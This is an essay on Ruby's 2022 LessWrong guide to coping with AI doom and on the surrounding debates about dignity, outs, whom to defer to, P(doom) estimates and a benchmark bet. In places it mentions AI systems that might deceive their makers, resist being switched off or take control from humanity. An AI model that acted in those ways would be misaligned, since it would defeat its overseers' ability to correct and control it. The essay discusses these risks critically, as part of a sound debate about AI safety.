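# Ruby's "A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom" and how people cope with pessimism about AI

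## The April 2022 post and its six pieces of advice

Ruby's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* is a post of advice for people who have come to believe that artificial intelligence will probably kill everyone. Ruby is on the team that runs LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, and published the post there on 13 April 2022, after two weeks in which many of the forum's readers had become frightened. The post contains six recommendations and a footnote, and takes about two minutes to read.

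Ruby assumes readers know some terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. A person's P(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and their timelines are their estimates of how soon somebody will build AGI. Timelines don't determine P(doom). Someone might expect AGI within five years and think it will go well, or expect it in fifty and think it will end in disaster.

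### Two weeks in April

The alarm began on 1 April with a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He wrote that humanity was plainly not going to solve alignment and that, with survival out of reach, people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. The date made some readers suspect a joke. A colleague clarified, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that the title and one of the answers near the end were jokes but the pessimism was sincere. That pessimism had been building for some time. Nate Soares wrote in a December 2020 strategy update, which MIRI recalled in its account of 2021 and 2022, that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

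On 4 April, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced Google's new language model in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. It had 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Two days later OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, an image generator. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) reported that a user only had to type "a corgi on a beach" to get a photorealistic picture of one. Looking back on that month in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby listed three events: Yudkowsky's post, PaLM and DALL-E 2.

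Ruby attributed the heightened concern to the combination of Yudkowsky's post, which gave people a reason to raise their P(doom), and the two releases, which gave them a reason to shorten their timelines. This seems right, since either alone would have been easier to dismiss.

Ruby lists the reactions: calls to pull "fire alarms", proposals for coping with the news, people deciding to go into alignment, and a marked rise in posts about AI. One reader wrote that Yudkowsky's post had brought them to tears, and another that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Ten of the sixteen posts in LessWrong's listing for 13 April, including Ruby's, were about AI, judging by their titles.

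In this debate, a "fire alarm" is a signal that lets people act on a danger without fear of looking silly. A LessWrong user called for one in *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that takes AI risk seriously.) Based on a week's papers, including the one on PaLM, the user thought it more than 30% likely that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The user proposed campaigning among AI researchers for limits on the use of computing power, and offered $1,000 to anyone who could raise a new objection to the underlying argument that nobody knows how to build a goal-pursuing AI that will let people switch it off.

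The replies were mostly worried about the campaign. One reader, who knew parts of the movement's leadership, saw no plan in the post and feared that effective altruists would use up their credibility on "some complicated plot" with no real chance of working. Another expected that, if the alarm succeeded, governments would respond with hasty policy and badly aimed bans. On 10 April the author withdrew the call as "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised, but stood by the probability. The episode was also discussed outside the forum. In Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), an economics blogger joked that LessWrong was one of the few places where people could shame you for not being Bayesian enough, then asked what the signal to act would be, given how badly people do at acting early in a pandemic. Ruby's post went up three days after the retraction.

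### The six points

The first recommendation is to "form your own models and anticipations". It is aimed at readers who hear an admired person proclaim doom, see everyone else reacting, and go straight to "aaahhhh". Ruby doesn't call this reaction wrong, but says it should come after a deliberate look at the arguments and evidence. Someone who has taken that look should be able to say what they expect to happen. Ruby gives two examples. One is a public offer, then four days old, to bet against people with short timelines, in which the bettors listed many specific things they did not expect AI to do. The other is *What 2026 looks like*, a written forecast.

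The next piece of advice is to "figure out your own psychology". Ruby guesses that people who conclude that P(doom) is high will each have to work out for themselves how to live with it. Whatever they settle on should keep them in touch with reality, or with their best estimate of it, even when that is uncomfortable, so they shouldn't lower the estimate just to feel calmer.

The third point, "be gentle with yourself", is the only one solely about feelings. Ruby thinks the realities are very upsetting and that coming to terms with them may take weeks, months or longer. Ruby twice calls this "okay" but doesn't suggest a technique for coping with it.

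Ruby's fourth piece of advice is not to take rash action and to be cautious about advocating it. As far as Ruby knew, even the people with the shortest timelines measured them in years, so a few weeks of thought would use up little of the remaining time. Ruby also argues that if bold new plans were needed, they had already been needed before the news. This second reason is weaker because it works only if the news didn't change how much time was left, and according to the fire-alarm post, it had changed a good deal. The first reason holds up even on that post's estimate of three to seven years, since a month of reflection would use up between one and three per cent of that time.

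The fifth recommendation, to be patient about contributing, follows from the same arithmetic. Ruby observes that people who feel the situation is dire can also start to feel urgency, though the two are different. Some readers may not be in a position to help now, but they have not failed and can work toward being able to help later.

Last, Ruby warns of the unilateralist's curse: when any one of many people can take an action that puts everyone at risk, the person who most overestimates its value tends to take it. Ruby was responding to a run of proposals on LessWrong that looked more like political action than research. Ruby grants that political action may be "very warranted", but says it often cannot be undone and changes the situation for everyone else involved. Ruby therefore advises anyone with such a plan to engage very seriously with the people who work on existential risk from AI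 (the risk of human extinction or of a comparable, permanent loss) before starting. If nobody has carried out a plan yet, Ruby adds, it is probably because others thought of it and saw how fraught it was.

Ruby thus wants people to reach their beliefs on their own but take political steps with others. The two fit together well enough, but the combination is somewhat awkward because those others are largely the same people whose alarm Ruby has just told readers not to absorb.

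The footnote to the first point adds to the awkwardness, because Ruby writes there that no broad consensus on P(doom) exists. Yudkowsky had spoken most recently, but others disagreed, and some of them hadn't posted about it lately. Researchers at MIRI itself disagreed. In a survey of them about a year earlier, the five who replied put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. All five estimates are dreadful, but the most hopeful respondent gave humanity a 34 per cent chance, seventeen times what the least hopeful gave.

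After denying that there is a consensus, Ruby leans towards Yudkowsky's view, "because I know more of his reasoning and find it compelling". One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky had a stronger argument that he had not shared, or whether anyone could go and read it. The question was fair, since Ruby had just advised people to think for themselves. A reader who cannot inspect the reasoning learns only that one more well-placed person is pessimistic, which is the kind of evidence Ruby wanted readers to stop relying on. Still, leaving out this preference would have been less honest, and Ruby closes the footnote by saying that even a real consensus would not excuse anyone from thinking the issue through.

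### What the post leaves open

Ruby points to three people's ways of living with a high P(doom), the matter that most distressed readers, but doesn't choose among them. Yudkowsky's approach was to take satisfaction in anything that improves humanity's odds, however poor they remain. Another LessWrong writer, under the username TurnTrout, argued that people shouldn't let their mood depend on the odds. Jeffrey Ladish ("landfish" on the forum) proposed in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) that people think like a losing card player who looks for the draws that could still win.

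The refusal to choose is partly defensible. Ladish found talk of dignity "demotivating and depressing" and allowed that other people have a different mental setup. If so, a single recommendation from a member of the forum's staff would have served some readers badly. But the post leaves someone in real distress with only three links and a caution about self-deception. Ruby came to see this as a gap, and in 2025 called the advice "fine" but "not really a full answer" to the weight of expecting to lose everyone.

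The post gives equally little detail on what a reader who wants to help might do, but commenters gave some practical advice. One person wanted to help but still needed to pay for rent and food, and did not feel articulate enough to apply for a grant. Others suggested 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and personal calls with a group called AI Safety Support. They explained that the Long-Term Future Fund's forms were not complicated and that the fund paid for people to learn new skills. The person had not known that 80,000 Hours gave individual advice.

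### How readers received it

The post has 33 comments and 246 points, LessWrong's running total of readers' votes. That is the highest score in the site's listing for 9 to 13 April, ahead of a post of editing tips for LessWrong's writers, which has 237. One commenter wrote "Remarkably sensible", and another called it "the most sensible post I've seen on LW these last few weeks" and thanked Ruby for saying what many people needed to hear.

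In the most personal reply, a reader described their own way of living with a high P(doom), which Ruby had said each person must find. The reader had first felt seriously worried in 2018, after hearing Yudkowsky on a podcast, and "Death With Dignity" had revived that fear without revealing any new danger. The reader then listed past catastrophes, including the Black Death, the Mongol conquests, the Holocaust and the Cambodian genocide, and reasoned that for the people caught in them, doom meant the death of everyone they knew, or of their culture. Those people probably had worse thoughts than a worried forum reader does. The reader concluded, "I'm not alone in worrying about the future", and found this "immensely comforting".

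The comfort comes from knowing that others have faced doom too, and it does not change the odds. It is also limited because, as Ruby wrote three years later, when everyone dies, a person cannot even take satisfaction in the thought that the people and things they care about will carry on. Most of the victims on that list could still hope that someone would survive.

One commenter who didn't accept the premise wondered whether, in twenty years, people would be amazed that a community so proud of its reasoning had come to believe in the end of the world, as so many religions had before it. The commenter sincerely preferred this outcome to the alternative. Someone replied that any observer will find that past predictions of extinction were wrong, because nobody would be alive to observe a correct one. This is true and weakens the comparison with failed prophecies, but it doesn't support the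 current prediction.

Advertisements for jobs at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, linked to the guide in 2023 and 2024. In May 2023, a commenter also linked to it under a user's appeal for support for a week-long picket of OpenAI's headquarters.

The post's most prominent endorsement came the same month, in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), which collected the advice accumulating on the forum and was enlarged in a second edition in April 2023. The entry for Ruby's post opens with "Start here" and recommends it as a preface that lets people read the rest with the right "epistemic distance". It quotes the post's second point, on finding what suits you and staying in touch with reality. Unlike Ruby's post, the collection tells anyone who fears a mental health crisis to consult a professional.

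The entries that follow Ruby's vary widely. John Wentworth relishes the difficulty of alignment as a worthy challenge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives reasons to think the outlook is better than people on the forum suppose. Scammell and DivineMango warn that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another, and they sort the entries by whether the writer is mainly concerned with wellbeing or with determination. They put Yudkowsky's post on dying with dignity under wellbeing, and the replies by TurnTrout and Ladish under determination.

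## How to stay motivated when survival looks unlikely

The three writers Ruby linked to, Yudkowsky, Ladish and TurnTrout, all want people to keep working on alignment. Yudkowsky thinks humanity will probably lose, and the other two accept this for the sake of argument. The three disagree about what people should aim for, and how they should feel, while doing work that will probably fail.

### Yudkowsky: dignity in place of survival

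Yudkowsky argues that if the chance of survival is so small that doubling it takes it "from 0% to 0%", people who work only for survival get no reward for their effort. He suggests that they change their goal, above all emotionally, to helping humanity die with more dignity. He uses "dignity" to mean whatever raises the log odds of survival, so people with the new goal would choose the same work. But the new goal is within reach, because many people can make humanity's attempt a little less feeble even though nobody can count on saving the world.

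One of Yudkowsky's examples is Chris Olah, a researcher who tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, this work would let somebody warn a company's managers that their AI might be planning to deceive them, and that the managers would find sensible-sounding reasons to carry on. He still thought humanity would die with more dignity if it had the warning than if nobody had tried to produce it. He felt the same about MIRI's research, because without it people would have faced the end wondering whether a serious effort might have been enough.

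Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity" still means fighting for survival. In the post's question-and-answer section, an imagined reader asks whether it means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he answers, since giving up would not raise anyone's odds. He did admit to trying a little less hard than before. He had worked himself to the point of burnout when he put the odds of survival nearer 50%, and he felt he could now be kind to himself.

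Much of Yudkowsky's post is about how desperate people go wrong. Someone invents a scheme, hears that it almost certainly won't work, and replies that everyone is dead otherwise, so they may as well assume it will. Yudkowsky objects that people rarely do this only once. They are tempted to make another convenient assumption with each piece of bad news, and the probabilities multiply. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being real. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out easier than expected and some people still understood the real situation well enough to take advantage of it.

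Yudkowsky treats ethics in a similar way. Someone might be tempted to lie to supporters about how much hope remains if they thought the money raised would save the world. He expects that it wouldn't, so they would give up their honesty for nothing. This argument works well for people as pessimistic as he is, but it weakens as hope rises, and it fails for someone who gives their scheme a 30% chance. His better arguments for less pessimistic people are that desperate schemes usually do harm their inventors overlook, and that good people can't cooperate if nobody can believe what they say.

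Yudkowsky meant nearly all of this, despite the April Fool's title and the mock retraction at the end. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague who clarified which parts were jokes, added that "0%" was a figure of speech, that MIRI had not given up, and that it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Yudkowsky had already spoken of "trying to die with more dignity" in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021. One commenter found it mean-spirited to blur sarcasm and sincerity about such a bleak subject, and knew of three people who had lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about the post.

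### Measuring dignity in bits

If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The log odds are the logarithm of the odds, and in base 2 each doubling of the odds adds one bit. An increase from 1% to 2% takes the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, a factor of 2.02, or about 1.01 bits. An increase from 80% to 90% takes the odds from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, or about 1.17 bits.

| Survival before | Survival after | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
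|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1.01 | 1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1.00 | 16.7 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.17 | 10 |

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post used the 1% and 80% cases to compare the two measures. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and the commenter puts it at 20%, and then researchers make a huge advance on a problem that both consider crucial. Yudkowsky's figure might fall to 98% and the commenter's to 10%. In percentage points, they seem to disagree about how much the advance matters, but in bits they nearly agree. Another reader imagined two survivors of a plane crash swimming west towards land. One thinks the shore is a few miles away and the other thinks it is a thousand, but they can agree on how far they have swum.

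Bits also add up, which could help people keep going. Ten bits, or ten doublings of the odds, would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%. The first doubling adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds nearly 17, but it would be silly to give the last contributor most of the credit, since the ten contributions could have come in any order. Someone who measures an early contribution in percentage points will think it worthless, even though it is a tenth of the total progress in bits.

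The objection is that people live or die according to the probability of survival, not its logarithm. This makes no difference when someone chooses between two certain improvements from the same starting point, because the one that adds more bits also adds more probability. It does matter for gambles. In one commenter's example, a person can choose either a flat 0.5% chance of survival or an even gamble between 0.1% and 1%. The gamble is better, since it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the flat chance, so anyone who maximises average bits will turn it down. The commenter also noticed that such a person might avoid learning how likely survival is, because when the odds are low, news that could move the estimate either way reduces the average number of bits. That would work against the attitude's purpose of keeping people facing facts.

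Yudkowsky replied that over the long term people should aim to raise the absolute probability of survival, and that bits are a short-term reward while the odds are still very low. He compared this to a gambler who expects more chances to bet, and so should stake only a fraction of their money on a 51% chance of doubling it. The reply answers most of the objection, because it makes dignity a way of encouraging oneself and doesn't change the final goal. It also means that people can't use bits to decide how much of their life to spend on alignment. Yudkowsky didn't use them that way either. He had worked hardest when he thought survival was near 50%, where each bit adds the most probability.

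A person could also look for motivation in the absolute probability of survival instead of in bits. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, which credits the thought to Ryan Greenblatt, argues that trying hard at long odds is still worth about as much, on average, as saving one planet's civilisation, because success could lead to a civilisation on a cosmic scale. Even counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, raising the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average.

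Such figures may not motivate anyone. When a reader suggested that people who think the work is futile would do better to spend their remaining time on other things of value, Bensinger replied that giving up early would be a miscalculation because so much is at stake. Another commenter disagreed, saying they would not sacrifice a large part of their present life for an astronomically small increase in the chance of a good future, and might have given up alignment research if they had Yudkowsky's odds. Changing the units won't settle this disagreement because it is about values.

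### Ladish: the same strategy under another name

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish calls his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's but objects to the name "dying with dignity". When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. Readers will still take the phrase in its ordinary sense even if Yudkowsky redefines it.

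Ladish's alternative came out of a conversation about Yudkowsky's post, in which a friend brought up a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which draws, or "outs", could still win the game and plan for one of them, even if it's unlikely. Trying to limit the damage is tempting, but it usually just means losing more slowly. A player using this strategy knows that most such games end in defeat, and keeps playing with care and some hope. Applied to AI, this would mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that could buy time.

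A Magic player can often work out their outs, the cards that would help. Joe Collman objected in the comments that in life nobody knows all their outs, and advised anyone who adopts the frame to imagine somebody screaming this at them until they feel it in their bones. A drastic plan to delay AI can look rational to someone who sees no other way to avoid losing. They may assume without realizing it that nobody else has a better idea, and their plan may then ruin chances they never noticed. Another commenter pointed out that a real out may still not be worth playing. In a card game any win beats any loss, but in life it matters a lot whether a painful measure improves the odds by 2% or by 0.02%.

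Ladish had already written that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and was frustrated at having to say more. He compared this to telling people to stand up to bullies and then having to add that they shouldn't murder anyone. He thought the larger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans, and that Yudkowsky's frame would further discourage people from trying. Someone answered that doing huge damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few misguided readers could cancel out the good that the essay did for the rest. Ladish conceded that the concern was legitimate, but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example isn't very reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway fell far short of its ambitions and still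 killed more than a dozen people.

Ladish also admitted that he didn't currently know of any outs. One commenter defended the dignity frame for that situation. When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, people can't rank plans by their chances, but they may still be able to tell which one is more dignified, meaning saner and more serious. The commenter compared this to tidying a program's code when you don't know where the bugs are. It's a good argument if people's sense of dignity follows the real odds better than their estimates do, but nobody in the discussion showed that it does.

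### AI_WAIFU and Turner: aiming to win

The commenter AI_WAIFU replied to Yudkowsky with some swearing, then argued that, whatever the best course of action might be, trying to help humanity die with dignity is emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future worth having, such as "a catgirl volcano lair", and expected the post to push readers into "ineffective doomerism". If humanity did survive, AI_WAIFU didn't want to look back on having aimed for less.

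In response, someone described a person who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be so valuable, and who can't bear to give up as the evidence against it mounts. That person would do better to try something more achievable, like inventing a flying car. The warning is fair, but the comparison is unkind to AI_WAIFU, since even Yudkowsky didn't think survival was impossible.

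Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, made the fuller case. He supposes that humanity is probably doomed and asks which theorem about ideal agents would require him to be glum about it. He argues that feelings are not beliefs, so a person can expect the worst and still feel strong and enjoy life. Nate Soares had given similar advice some years before. He wrote that many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" that they dutifully set to match the state of the world, and that they should stop doing this.

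Turner argues that if people who expect to have ten years left go home to spend them with family, nobody will be around to make use of a lucky break. Resources, skill and strength help with almost any goal, so good plans look much the same whether the world is doomed or hopeful. He wanted people to build better institutions, train newcomers and offer large cash prizes for ideas, and to make close friends and have fun while they did it. When a reader asked Yudkowsky what a newcomer to alignment should do, he had no advice. Turner would tell the newcomer that the odds are poor, but would still advise mastering deep learning, because a breakthrough might one day need more people than the field has.

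Turner uses a thought experiment to argue against aiming for dignity. Your mother is starving in a vault secured by professionals, and you have no experience as a burglar. Turner thinks you'll search better if you look for plans that get her out than if you look for dignified plans, and you can do so while remembering that you will probably fail. He quotes an old essay of Yudkowsky's on how easily people satisfy themselves that they have tried. For example, someone who only wants to *try* to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket.

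This is the best objection to the dignity frame, because it concerns the quality of people's work as well as their mood. Yudkowsky's definition does rule out token efforts, since they don't improve the odds of survival. But people award their own dignity points, and he has also told them not to set their hearts on surviving, so they have the opportunity and an excuse to score themselves generously.

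Turner's position depends on separating feelings from forecasts, which not everyone can do. When one commenter wrote that people can face reality without feeling terrible, another replied that they couldn't do that at will and were going drinking. Turner calls feelings "harder-to-control" actions and limits his claims to people who function as he does.

If people can learn to be effective whatever odds they believe in, they have good reason to do so. A later contribution to this debate, *dying with whimsy*, argues that people with this ability are the most capable of succeeding, whether or not doom is likely. Estimates of the risk vary widely and change with the news, so motivation that depends on them will be unreliable. The writer says that absorbing this emotionally took a while.

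### What readers reported

Nobody in these discussions had measured which attitude works, so the only evidence is what people said about themselves and their friends. Yudkowsky's post convinced one reader to try to solve alignment. Another decided to "somewhat radically" reorient their life, and a third felt calmer. But one reader found the post full of despair and wondered whether to live purely for pleasure. A computer science student at MIT, one of three friends deciding what to specialise in, wrote that the post had persuaded two of them not to work on AI or alignment. Ladish had talked to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail, though Ladish didn't know how common this was.

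The most striking claim on the other side came about a year later, when a commenter said they wouldn't be surprised if most people who had entered alignment since April 2022 had done so mainly because of the post. The commenter was guessing from occasional conversations with newcomers, which are a skewed sample because someone in the field doesn't meet the people who stayed away.

Almost all of these people were reacting to the forecast. The newcomers said they hadn't realised how dire things were, the student reasoned from the premise that Yudkowsky was right, and the researcher was tired of hearing that plans would fail. Their accounts are decent evidence that some people get involved because of a prominent person's pessimism and others are driven away by it. We can infer little from them about what would have happened if Yudkowsky had published the same forecast and told everyone to play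 to their outs.

Fewer people commented on the dignity frame itself, and they disagreed. Ladish and AI_WAIFU found it deadening. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the word "dignity" upsetting, and someone at MIRI apologised and suggested that somebody write instructions for making a browser replace it with something sillier. But several commenters preferred dignity to outs. One of them reasoned that people who have already faced the likelihood of death should be less prone to panic when AGI is close.

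Bensinger replied to AI_WAIFU that dignity helps people avoid losing touch with reality, while defiance helps them avoid losing motivation. Since minds differ, he said, people should try several frames and keep whichever works for them. It's hard to recommend anything firmer on this evidence, but people will learn which frame feels better much sooner than they learn which one keeps them realistic. One commenter suspected that readers liked Ladish's essay because it was less depressing than Yudkowsky's, not because it directed their work anywhere useful. Another suggested using both approaches, starting with a period of mourning and then focusing on outs in daily work.

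When Ruby reviewed the three essays in 2025, he preferred Yudkowsky's. He wrote that its approach "basically works for me", and his only criticism was that Yudkowsky should have defined dignity much earlier, so that nobody would think he was telling people to give up. Ruby thought Ladish's essay was mostly fine but worried that its frame makes it easier to slip into fantasy, and that it favours complete plans for victory over useful pieces of work, such as better tools for understanding what AI systems are doing. He also doubted that many people can stay motivated by a goal they give very low odds. If they are really motivated by playing to their outs as well as possible, their motivation is the same as what Yudkowsky calls dignity.

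Ruby agreed with much of Turner's essay but disliked its tone, which seemed closer to denial than to making room for a grim reality. On the vault, Ruby thought that looking for dignified plans is a worse way to search only for people who are bad at making them. He recalled that when his wife had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he wouldn't look back and think of something untried that might have helped. She was well five years later. Ruby wasn't sure whether this supported Yudkowsky's view, Turner's, or a third.

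## Whose estimate to trust, and when to act on it

The main discussion under *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* began with a self-described layperson who couldn't see how to follow its first recommendation. The layperson had read LessWrong for a long time and could roughly explain a few of the field's technical problems, but couldn't tell which experts were right about them. Another user with a similar background had tried asking and, in the layperson's view, got familiar answers and some hostility from Yudkowsky. The layperson could therefore only go by what other people seemed to believe. The largest group of commenters seemed to be saying that the layperson was going to die, and that the dignified response was to quit their job, take out loans and rush through an advanced degree in machine learning.

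A second reader felt the same way but trusted the feeling less. They saw good arguments for the danger and no decisive reply, but suspected that the right blogs could put them in the same state about climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering. They called the resulting paralysis "a sort of epistemic learned helplessness". It's reasonable to distrust being convinced by clever writers, but reassuring writers can be clever too, and anyone who distrusts both will carry on with whatever they were already doing.

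Ruby replied that a person should be quite convinced before borrowing money to study, and that the apparent mood of LessWrong was unlikely to be enough. He hoped that someone would soon post more detailed arguments to help people avoid an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's beliefs without adding evidence. Other commenters pointed out that grants made a loan unnecessary, and that safety organisations also needed software engineers, operations staff and people to run local groups. This advice was useful because someone needs far less confidence to try a part-time course than to go into debt for a degree.

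One commenter thought the layperson was underrating themselves, since Yudkowsky's argument requires little knowledge of machine learning. The argument is that safe AGI requires solving at least one of several problems, and nobody knows how to solve any of them or has a plan for finding out. On this view, stumbling on an answer and coordinating worldwide are both unlikely too, so the outlook is gloomy. A layperson can follow this, but will find it much harder to judge how often researchers stumble on answers, or whether a plan that one expert calls hopeless is any good.

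### How much weight to give Yudkowsky

In the longest reply, a commenter called Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier, even among safety researchers close to LessWrong, who tended to take positions with "striking levels of confidence but not commensurately-striking levels of accuracy". The commenter saw little reason to defer to him more than to researchers such as Carl Shulman or Paul Christiano, and perhaps not much more than to a good general forecaster who had watched a few introductory videos. In the commenter's view, learning that Yudkowsky was gloomy should barely change a sensible average of informed opinion. If opinion on LessWrong had moved a lot, the commenter blamed his cultural influence and "internet cabin fever". The commenter did not mean this as reassurance, since even a risk of one in a thousand would be ample cause for concern.

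Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a similar case in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He noticed that "Death With Dignity" caused an uproar despite containing almost no new arguments, and concluded that people were responding to Yudkowsky's belief itself. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone. But as a young man, Yudkowsky had also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, probably within a decade, and had spent years trying to prevent it. Garfinkel added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't always the best judge of it, because overconfidence can lead someone to accept an idea before others do.

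Garfinkel later admitted that he had used the examples that came to mind, without checking whether they were representative, and that his main claim needed more support. That's a substantial concession, because a list of someone's mistakes doesn't show how often they are wrong. One critic replied that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that quieter people look reliable only because they never made a large claim. The critic thought deference was for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and mattered much less for choosing a probability. Garfinkel answered that people in effective altruism already took AI risk seriously, and now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

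Both can be right. A reader can study Yudkowsky's arguments more closely than almost anyone else's and still discount his near-certainty. Another commenter suggested doing this by moving towards "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom".

The detailed arguments Ruby had hoped for appeared within ten weeks. On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long list of reasons to expect failure. Christiano replied two weeks later with 46 points of agreement and disagreement. He agreed that AI might well take control from humanity, and that it might happen fast. But he expected researchers to learn a good deal from failures in weaker systems first, and AI to speed up alignment research before it could take over. The layperson still had two experts who disagreed, but could now see that they disagreed about how much we can learn about strong systems from weak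 ones.

Estimates have stayed far apart since then. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their prediction. A blogger who reviewed it put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Also in September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. At the end of the year Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, predicted in *You will be OK* that AI would most likely improve most people's lives vastly, though he allowed for outcomes in which nobody is OK.

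These people are not all estimating the same thing. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either figure could be called his P(doom).

Since nobody can settle which estimate is right, we can ask whether too much optimism or too much pessimism would be worse. Olle Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician, gave the obvious arguments that too much optimism may lead decision-makers to press ahead with unsafe technology, and that too much pessimism may lead researchers and the public to give up. He began to take the second danger more seriously when Yudkowsky published his two 2022 posts.

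### Whether a small risk should change a life

The layperson was really asking whether to quit their job. Justis Mills argued in *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* that most people shouldn't make such changes. He started with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI this century, which Ord thought could be off by a factor of three either way. Mills divided it by five because broad forecasts about the distant future are so unreliable. He compared the resulting 2% with the lifetime chances of dying in a car crash (about 1%), of an opioid overdose (1.5%) and of cancer (14%). People considering having a child know about all three risks, and most still go ahead.

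Mills supported his discount by listing things that could upend any forecast made today, including a war between great powers, a breakthrough in another field, and entertainment so absorbing that innovation slows down. He also distrusted the mood around the subject because he had seen young people conclude that climate change will probably end the world, which it very likely won't.

Mills himself said that the factor of five is a matter of instinct. A discount like this makes sense for one detailed story, because any step can fail, but less sense for an outcome that many different stories lead to. Surprises can also make a risk larger. His comparison with car crashes works for someone planning their own life, to whom it makes little difference how many others die at the same time, but not for a government. A 2% chance of losing eight billion people is as bad, on average, as losing 160 million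 for certain. Mills accepted this much, and thought it sensible for many talented people to work on the problem.

A reader pointed out that Mills had mostly argued that the risk is low, although his title had led them to expect an argument for keeping one's plans even if it's high. Zvi Mowshowitz made that argument in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He wrote that normal life is worth living even for someone who expects doom fairly soon. He thought the real risk of nuclear war during the Cold War should not have radically changed what people did unless they could affect it. This is better advice for laypeople than Mills's because they can follow it without first deciding whose estimate to believe.

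The exception covers people who choose their careers for the good they can do. In *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022) urged anyone who thinks most moral value lies in the future to consider working on AI or on something that will influence it. They were more than 75% confident, and said the main thing that could change their minds was the size of the risk from engineered diseases. Their argument doesn't depend on a P(doom) anywhere near Yudkowsky's.

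### Scoring the two forecasts

The first of Ruby's two examples of independent thinking was a bet that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in April 2022. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, and they offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version that ran to 2030, in which their opponents would stake $3,000 to win $1,000. They worried that the call for a fire alarm would push leaders of effective altruism to act hastily.

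| Milestone | Status on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Unclear: GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, but the bet required every subject |
| A training run of 10^30 operations, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Not known to have happened |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
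| Over 80% at the first attempt on the hardest APPS programming problems | Unclear: developers had moved to newer tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Not met |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Not met |

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose the bet if AI met two of the milestones. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% on a sample of the MATH problems in 2024. The following summer AI models reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, though *Hurtling through 2026* notes that they all failed the sixth problem. Both bettors had already conceded. By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose, and he conceded in March 2023, eleven months after making the offer. Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett wrote that the bet had been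 a really bad one even for someone with long timelines, because anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen where scores were heading.

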